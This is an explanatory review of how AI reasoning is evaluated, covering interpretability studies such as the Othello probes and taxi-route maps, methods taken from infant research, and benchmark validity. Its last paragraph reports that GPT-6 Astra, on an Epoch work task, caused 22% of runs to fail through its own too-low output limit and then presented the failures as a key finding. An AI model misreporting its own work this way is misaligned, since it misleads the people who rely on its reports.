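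To look for failures that belong to one particular use of a rule, Beger and colleagues compared giving a model five different tests once each with giving it one test five times. Here are two imaginary models that both fail 5% of tests on average, followed by the real result:

| Model | At least one failure, five different tests | At least one failure, one test five times |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every test 5% of the time | 22.6% | 22.6% |
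| Fails one test 25% of the time and never fails the others | 25% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 20.2% |

The first model makes random slips, so its chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵ whether it takes five different tests or repeats one test five times. The second model has a specific weakness. Five different tests always include the one it sometimes fails, but a single test chosen at random is that one only a fifth of the time, so repeating it five times gives a 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or 15.3%, chance of at least one failure.

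GPT-5.4 falls between the two. The difference of about five points is statistically significant, but it comes from only 20 puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 had passed before. Without the constrained generation test, the difference shrinks to 0.6 points (15.0% against 14.4%). This is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can use a rule in one way but not in another.

Beger and colleagues' other evidence compares each model's program with its answers on the other tests. On the public puzzles, when the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer, so the low figure is no surprise. It is more useful to ask how often models with a correct program went wrong at all. Pooling their counts for all five models gives:

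| Test | Wrong answers, public puzzles | Wrong answers, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, per pair | 7% | 19% |
| Constrained generation | 16% | 40% |
| Inversion | 10% | 30% |

These failures are the closest match to GPT-4o's poem, and they are common on the new puzzles. However, each test used a new conversation, where the model saw the examples but not its own program. It may have worked out the right rule in one conversation and a different rule in another. If a model still failed with its own correct program in the prompt, that would be much better evidence of a gap between stating a rule and applying it.

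## Evidence from inside the network

In the grid-puzzle tests, a model that wrote the right program and then misjudged an example may have worked out a different rule in each conversation. Its answers can't show whether it did, because different procedures can produce the same answers, as LOOK-UP's table and EQUATION's formula sometimes do.

The neuroscientist David Marr wanted to explain information-processing systems at three levels: the problem the system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. Keller and Eisenmann point out that people chose a language model's training objective, wrote its software and built its hardware. But people still don't know what procedure training produced by adjusting billions of numbers, so researchers look inside the network to find out.

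### Reading and editing a network's activity

As a network processes a text, each layer produces vectors, whose numbers researchers can record. In probing, they train a small separate program called a probe to use these numbers to predict some fact, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the network's activity contains information about that fact. In an intervention, researchers change the numbers and check whether the network's output changes as they predicted.

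A probe can find information that the network never uses. A thermometer and a thermostat on the same wall both carry information about the temperature, but to find out which controls the heating, you would have to warm each in turn and see whether the boiler switches off. Similarly, an intervention changes a network's internal state and tests whether its output changes, so it gives stronger evidence than a probe that the network uses the information. This matters for claims about world models because one definition that Chen and colleagues quote requires a world model to affect behaviour, which probing alone can't establish.

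### The Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only the names of squares, such as E3, without a board, the rules or any indication of which squares were neighbours.

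The network's first choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, but only 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, the retrained network still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

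They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, while a two-layer probe can detect more complicated patterns. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

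The untrained network is an important control because a two-layer probe might be able to calculate the board from traces of the moves alone, and an untrained network carries such traces too. Since the probe did badly on the untrained network, training must have made the board much easier to read.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports linear representations in the same network. The failure of the first linear probes was therefore misleading, and a probe that finds nothing may have been trained to detect the wrong feature.

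Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network to test whether the network used it. Suppose a row reads black, white, empty, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. If the network uses its board, it should stop treating the move as legal when the researchers change the disc's colour inside the network, even though the list of moves stays the same.

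The researchers adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They had to repeat this in each later layer, because otherwise the network tended to restore the disc's original colour from activity they hadn't edited. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had changed nothing.

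The researchers also tested boards that no legal game could produce. The average was even lower, at 0.06 errors compared with a baseline of 2.59. This is the most convincing result, since the network can't have learned its answers for those boards from any game in its training data.

The finding extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled examples.

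### Taxi directions and an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on Manhattan taxi trips, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "East" and "North". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering. Between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the routes they produced were valid. A probe could also usually identify the current intersection from a network's activity.

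Vafa and colleagues doubted that this was enough, and used a version of the game Connect Four to explain why. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Checking one move at a time therefore can't reveal that the program keeps no record of the board.

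Their own test relies on the fact that how a driver reached an intersection makes no difference to where the driver can go next:

1. Choose an intersection and a destination.
2. Give the network two different routes to that intersection.
3. Have it continue the first route to the destination 30 times, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1%.
4. Check whether it also gives every one of those turns a probability above 1% after the second route. A single exception counts as failure.

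A second test checks the reverse, whether the network allows different continuations from different places when the map requires it.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places, different continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
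| Random wandering | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

These scores make the networks look worse than they are. A network trained only on the shortest routes has good reason to give a legal but roundabout turn a tiny probability, which lowers its score in the last column. The first test is also very strict. Suppose a network treats the two routes alike on 99.9% of turns, and each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns. If its lapses are independent, its chance of passing is:

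0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41, or 41%

So a network could fail this test more than half the time even if its map were nearly consistent. When Vafa and colleagues counted only the next turn, the network trained on random wandering scored 100% instead of 50%.

Their other evidence, which is harder to explain away, is a map of the streets that each network's directions implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added a new one only when the directions required it. The map from the random-wandering network had streets that started in one direction but led in another, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct directions at the same rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes weren't just occasional random errors.

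The researchers also forced detours on the networks. When they replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones, the network trained on the shortest routes completed only 8% of its trips, down from 99%. The network trained on random wandering still completed 97% when they replaced half the turns. This network coped best with detours even though its published map was impossible, so a flawed map can evidently support quite flexible driving.

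All these tests use only the network's outputs, but they show how little a successful probe can mean. A probe could read the current intersection from the shortest-route network's activity 91% of the time, but the network didn't use this information consistently enough to get around a few detours. Vafa and colleagues didn't edit the network's representation of the intersection, so they couldn't tell what effect it had on the outputs.

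They also retested the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed the same-place test 98% of the time, which fits the evidence from editing its internal board. The one trained on championship games passed 0% of the time, although its moves were usually legal and a probe could recover most of the board from its internal state. GPT-4 showed a similar mismatch on seating puzzles. It solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it passed the test only 21% of the time.

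### Symbols in language models

Board games and street maps are a long way from language. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, a full-sized language model from Meta, as it completed patterns of random words:

| Rule | First example | Second example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
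| ABA | lamp river lamp | cloud fork cloud | stone glove _ | stone |
| ABB | lamp river river | cloud fork fork | stone glove _ | glove |

Llama got 95% of these right. Because the words are random, associations between them are no help. Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, which are the units within a layer that carry information from one word to another:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it matches.
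2. In middle layers, other heads use the marks from the finished examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. In late layers, a third group finds the word that plays this part in the question and makes it the likely answer.

To test the first step, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp" is an A at the end of "lamp river lamp" and a B at the end of "river lamp lamp". When they copied the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, Llama's preference shifted towards the other rule's answer. The word was "lamp" in both prompts, so the heads must have been passing on its role.

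Yang and colleagues also found that switching off the most important heads in any one of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. They had to switch off nearly all of the less relevant heads from the same layers to get the same effect.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and others had argued that networks couldn't reason abstractly as people do without built-in machinery for symbols. Llama seems to have learned such machinery from text. But the result also gives some support to the view behind Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument, that abstract reasoning requires symbols in some form. The symbols weren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' output still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why familiar content affects how well models reason.

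Smolensky's recipe for combining words and roles left open whether a network would learn anything like it from examples. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, found that seven language models had learned something like it. The researchers fitted a formula based on the recipe to each model's vectors. When they replaced the vectors with the formula's output, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

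The researchers could also edit the structure. After a model processed "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if it had been given "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This weakens Fodor's objection that a word's vector can't cause anything once it is combined with others. But the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and a different formula might fit just as well.

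### Equal scores with different mechanisms

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. They swapped a network's internal mark for A with its mark for B and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule gives.

One experiment varied how many words always played the same role during training. All the networks scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions. The swap changed 98% of answers when any word could be an A or a B, but almost none when every word had a fixed role, presumably because those networks had learned which words were As and which were Bs.

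Reversing the words' usual roles exposed this shortcut in networks with a vocabulary of 100 words. These networks failed the test if each word had always had the same role in training. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed even after such training. A behavioural test could therefore detect the difference, but only after someone had thought of the right test.

The mechanism could change while accuracy stayed high. Some networks with small vocabularies reached 95% accuracy while the swap still had little effect, but it began to work after much more training.

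Varied training data mattered much more than the design of the network. With enough variety, even networks without attention learned to use the marks. This partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why networks should be systematic at all.

The study also shows why findings from small networks may not apply to large ones. Li and Webb's transformers developed only the first of the three mechanisms found in Llama, and they applied the rule to new words differently. If the mechanisms differ on such a simple task, a representation of the board in an Othello network is weak evidence that a large language model represents the wider world in a comparable way.

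### Analogies that a model does not report

Inspecting a model's internals might also reveal abilities that don't show in its answers. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with direct questions on two tasks. The tasks were to find phrases with parallel wording or meaning in Augustine's Latin sermons, and to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the true matches come near the top of the ranking.

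| Task | Small Llama model, probed | Small Llama model, asked | GPT-5.2, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Story analogies | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small model encodes the parallel phrases but can't use this knowledge when asked. Tests of grammar show a similar gap between the probabilities a model assigns and its answers to direct questions.

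However, the probe's score of 0.93 is weak evidence that the small model recognises the parallels. Parallel phrases usually occur close together in a sermon, and ranking phrases by distance alone scores 0.98. The probe worked from the model's activity over the whole sermon, so it may have relied on the phrases' positions. The prompts removed that cue by listing the phrases in random order. The probe had also trained on labelled examples. A fairer test would use only phrases that are equally far apart.

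### Adding numbers by trigonometry

Sometimes inspection uncovers a method that no schoolchild would use. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number on a kind of spiral, which combines its rough size with its position on several dials. The dials have 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. To add 37 and 85:

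1. On the dial with 10 marks, 37 is at 7. Turning it 85 marks further brings it to 2, so the answer ends in 2.
2. On the dial with 100 marks, the same turn goes from 37 to 22, so the last two digits are 22.
3. The rough size is about 120, so the answer is 122 and not 22.

The other two dials provide a check, since 122 is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

A position on a dial is an angle, which a network can store as a cosine and a sine. It could then add two angles with a rule from trigonometry:

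cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do this, but couldn't isolate the step.

The researchers have better evidence for the spiral. They gave GPT-J, one of the three models, an addition problem with its first number changed, then replaced that number's vector with the spiral's approximation of the original number's vector. This raised the score of the original problem's answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for an ordinary curve. Removing the spiral from the vector harmed the model's addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

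The method is mathematically sound, so rejecting it because people don't add this way would be an example of anthropocentric bias. It is also partly familiar, since the last digit of a number works like a dial with ten marks. But a sound method doesn't guarantee accurate answers. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, while Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. The evidence for the dial method is weakest in Llama, so it may also be using another method. Models that split numbers into separate digits must need further steps.

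Addition is also a narrow skill. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow skills like this one, or for single concepts such as Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge. They have not yet found a structure that reliably accounts for an ability as broad as reasoning, so claims about such abilities still rest mainly on how models behave in tests.

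## Methods from infant and animal research, and how AI benchmarks measure up

Researchers who study babies and animals also have to rely mainly on behaviour, because their subjects can't explain their choices. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell recommends these researchers' methods to people who test AI and illustrates them with a long dispute about babies.

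### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing circle

In 2007, J. K. Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies as young as six months prefer characters who help others. The babies watched wooden shapes with googly eyes act out two scenes. In both, a circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene, a triangle pushed the circle to the top from below, and in the other, a square pushed it down from above. When the babies could reach for either shape, almost all of them chose the triangle that had helped.

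Babies might prefer upward motion to downward motion, so the researchers ran control experiments to test this and similar explanations. The babies showed no clear preference in the controls, which seemed to leave helping as the reason.

In 2012, a group led by D. Scarf noticed another difference between the scenes. The circle bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, but it didn't bounce in the scene with the square. Perhaps the babies just enjoyed the bouncing. Scarf's group varied when the circle bounced, so that the two explanations predicted different choices:

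| When the circle bounced | Prediction if babies prefer helpers | Prediction if babies like bouncing | What babies tended to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after the help | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| At the bottom, after the hindering | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| In both scenes | Helper | No preference | About half chose each |

Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments, which indicated that slight differences in how Scarf's group staged the scenes might have kept babies from recognising that the circle was trying to get up the hill. A baby who doesn't recognise this can't see the triangle's push as help, and might choose based on the bouncing instead.

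In 2024, a third group published a much larger replication of the original study, with babies tested in 37 laboratories. The babies showed no significant preference for the helper. This is strong evidence against the claim that babies reliably choose helpers, but weaker evidence that they can't tell helping from hindering, since a baby could notice the difference and not care which shape to touch.

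Mitchell considers this kind of exchange common in psychology and rare in AI. The argument over altered alphabets, in which Mitchell took part, is an exception, but it also shows that newer models can overtake the ones researchers are still debating. Researchers studying babies in 2024 had the same kind of subject as those in 2007, but by the time Webb and colleagues published their reply about GPT-4 in 2025, companies had already released much stronger reasoning models.

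### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell draws six principles from this research:

1. Be aware of your tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to smile is actually terrified, and a robot's smile is a programmed movement.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and run controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
3. Vary the questions, to check that success doesn't depend on details that shouldn't matter.
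4. Be curious about how the subject arrives at its answers. Many children can count before they understand that numbers stand for quantities.
5. Consider whether a failure reflects a lack of competence or an obstacle to performance.
6. Analyse errors, and take negative results seriously.

Other researchers had made similar proposals. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank compares testing a language model to meeting aliens, and points out that his field has long studied another "alien intelligence", human children. Anna Ivanova has written a guide to evaluating language models' cognitive abilities. Rane and colleagues apply principles from animal research to transitive inference, the step from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C".

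Transitive inference illustrates why the second principle matters. Suppose a pigeon learns from separate pairs that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E. If it then chooses A over E, it may only have learned that A always wins and E always loses. A choice between B and D is a better test, because each won in one pair and lost in another during training.

Lin illustrates the third principle with a study that found GPT models had humanlike preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Labels have no bearing on whom to save, so the original preferences were poor evidence of moral reasoning.

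Errors can also reveal how a model arrives at its answers. Mitchell cites *Embers of autoregression*, which found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct output was text it was less likely to have seen in training, even though the task was equivalent. An overall accuracy score would have hidden this pattern, which suggests that training to predict text still influenced GPT-4's answers.

According to Mitchell, AI conferences often dismiss replications as "incremental", and researchers who report negative results are told that AI is improving too fast for such results to matter. The second complaint is fair if a paper uses old models to make claims about current ones. But a flaw in a test remains when models improve. For example, a test of argument comprehension that rewards a model for noticing the word "not" will be just as misleading for the next model.

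### Crediting too much or too little

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf worry more that researchers will deny models abilities they have. They distinguish two kinds of bias. One is treating a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability, when an auxiliary demand or some other obstacle may have caused it. The other is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it, such as the dials that some models use for addition.

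On their view, a failure counts against a model's competence only if such obstacles don't explain it. Similarly, a model's use of an unfamiliar method isn't a reason to deny that it has an ability. Finding out how widely the method works is more useful.

The history of infant research supports their concern. The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that babies younger than about nine months don't understand that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for a toy under a cloth. Many later researchers concluded that younger babies do understand this. They may fail to search because they forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it.

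Testers could avoid these obstacles by recording only where babies look. But a baby can look longer at something for many reasons, so this easier test needs its own controls. Controls can add new demands. Kosinski's control stories, for example, guarded against a shortcut but also gave models more chances to make mistakes.

To see the conflict in numbers, suppose that 100 models have an ability and 100 lack it. An easy test can be passed with a shortcut. A strict test removes most of the shortcut but adds demands that trip up some of the capable models. With made-up pass rates:

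| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Share of passing models that are capable | Share of failing models that are capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 69% | 14% |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 92% | 30% |

Someone who claims that models have an ability should prefer the strict test, because passing it is better evidence for the ability, and someone who denies it should prefer the easy test, because failing that is better evidence against it. In the theory-of-mind dispute, researchers did the opposite. Kosinski based his first claims of success on stories without controls, and Ullman based his evidence of failure on stories with an added complication.

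A tester can reduce the conflict by measuring the added demands separately. Lewis and Mitchell, for example, checked that GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. This ruled out an obvious obstacle, though the later argument about counting showed that it didn't rule out every one.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

AI researchers usually measure abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well benchmark creators establish construct validity.

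The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about each.

| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
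| Gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Made a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The shortage of human baselines is a particular problem for claims about understanding, such as those based on Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

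These percentages are rough. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their average agreement was only about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. And it mostly recorded what authors had done to support their benchmarks, which is an imperfect guide to quality because authors can argue carefully for a bad test or offer no argument for a good one.

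Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. They illustrate them with GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Apple's researchers later turned into templates:

| Recommendation | Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | The definition is clear, but the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, which the test doesn't separate |
| Measure only that ability | The problems also require arithmetic, so it would be better to accept an expression and let a computer work it out |
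| Choose representative questions | The questions are varied and people checked them, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The creators wrote new questions, so this isn't a problem |
| Prepare for contamination | The test needs a private set of questions, and models have done worse on similar new ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | The sample is large, and the creators report how much scores varied between runs |
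| Analyse errors | The creators didn't do this, though later researchers did |
| Justify the test's validity | The creators explain how it improves on earlier tests, but not how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths, but that people should be more careful when using it as evidence of logical reasoning. Accepting expressions as answers would have helped with one part of the dispute over Apple's new versions, because arithmetic slips with larger numbers could no longer lower a score.

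The third recommendation matters because a set of questions can be unrepresentative even if every question is good. AIME, a school maths contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with larger numbers. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review took some of their questions from whatever data was readily available.

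### Comparing a test with other tests

Some researchers want to judge a test by how its scores relate to those of other tests. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other abilities and to observable behaviour. Freiesleben argues that benchmarks for language models should follow this approach, in four steps:

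1. Specify which simple tasks make up the ability and how it should relate to other abilities.
2. Design a test for each task.
3. Check whether the scores are related as expected.
4. If they aren't, revise the tests or the network.

Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because no one has found a mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies a particular use of a score, but their approach helps less in defining the ability.

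In Freiesleben's example, reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. They should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Suppose four models get these made-up scores:

| Model | Size | Reasoning | Working memory | Emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 40 | 35 | 50 |
| B | Small | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| C | Large | 70 | 65 | 70 |
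| D | Large | 80 | 75 | 80 |

Reasoning and working memory are correlated, as the network predicts, and the correlation is perfect, which is higher than anyone would expect in practice. But reasoning also correlates at 0.9 with emotional intelligence, so the reasoning test seems to be measuring something it shouldn't.

The likely reason is that the large models do better at everything. To remove the effect of size, we can compare each model with the average for models of its size. On reasoning, A and C are 5 points below that average, while B and D are 5 above. On emotional intelligence, A and D are 5 above, while B and C are 5 below. The differences in reasoning still correlate perfectly with those in working memory, but they don't correlate at all with those in emotional intelligence, so the original correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence came from size.

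*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model of scores from many benchmarks. Psychologists' usual statistical models leave out size, which has no equivalent in people, so they tend to extract an "ability" that mostly reflects how large a language model is. An approach that computer scientists use to predict scores ignores measurement error. In Kearns's statistical model, a language model's size affects its abilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some error. It predicted results on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the computer scientists' approach did.

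Correlations can't establish validity by themselves, because two tests that models can pass using the same shortcut would also correlate strongly. It is also unclear whether a network from human psychology suits language models. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that models can reason very well while having very poor working memory. Either the tests are at fault, or these abilities are related differently in models. Freiesleben would often suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature and because starting from the human network keeps words like "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning. But if researchers kept revising tests until models showed the human pattern, they would build in the bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

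### Epoch AI's work tasks

A good test should also predict how a model will do outside the test, which psychologists call predictive validity. In another of Freiesleben's examples, a company that picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score needs to know that models with higher scores fill in tax forms better.

The research organisation Epoch AI measures models in two ways that allow such a comparison. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It also gives models tasks from its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people.

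In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models could do Epoch's work to the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they led the index.

This shows a limit to what the index can predict, but models with higher scores might still do better on the tasks. Two earlier models were close together on both measures. Lee gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that both models averaged 65% on the work tasks in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this round had only 11 tasks, so the averages could depend a good deal on which tasks Epoch chose.

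A single number also hides differences between models. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. For someone choosing between the two models for software work, the software version is probably a better guide than the overall index.

The work tasks also have a validity problem. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work models can do. A score of 65% also doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job. The points may come from the easier parts of each task, and an employee would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

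Some of those mistakes are more informative than the average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although the limit it had set caused them.
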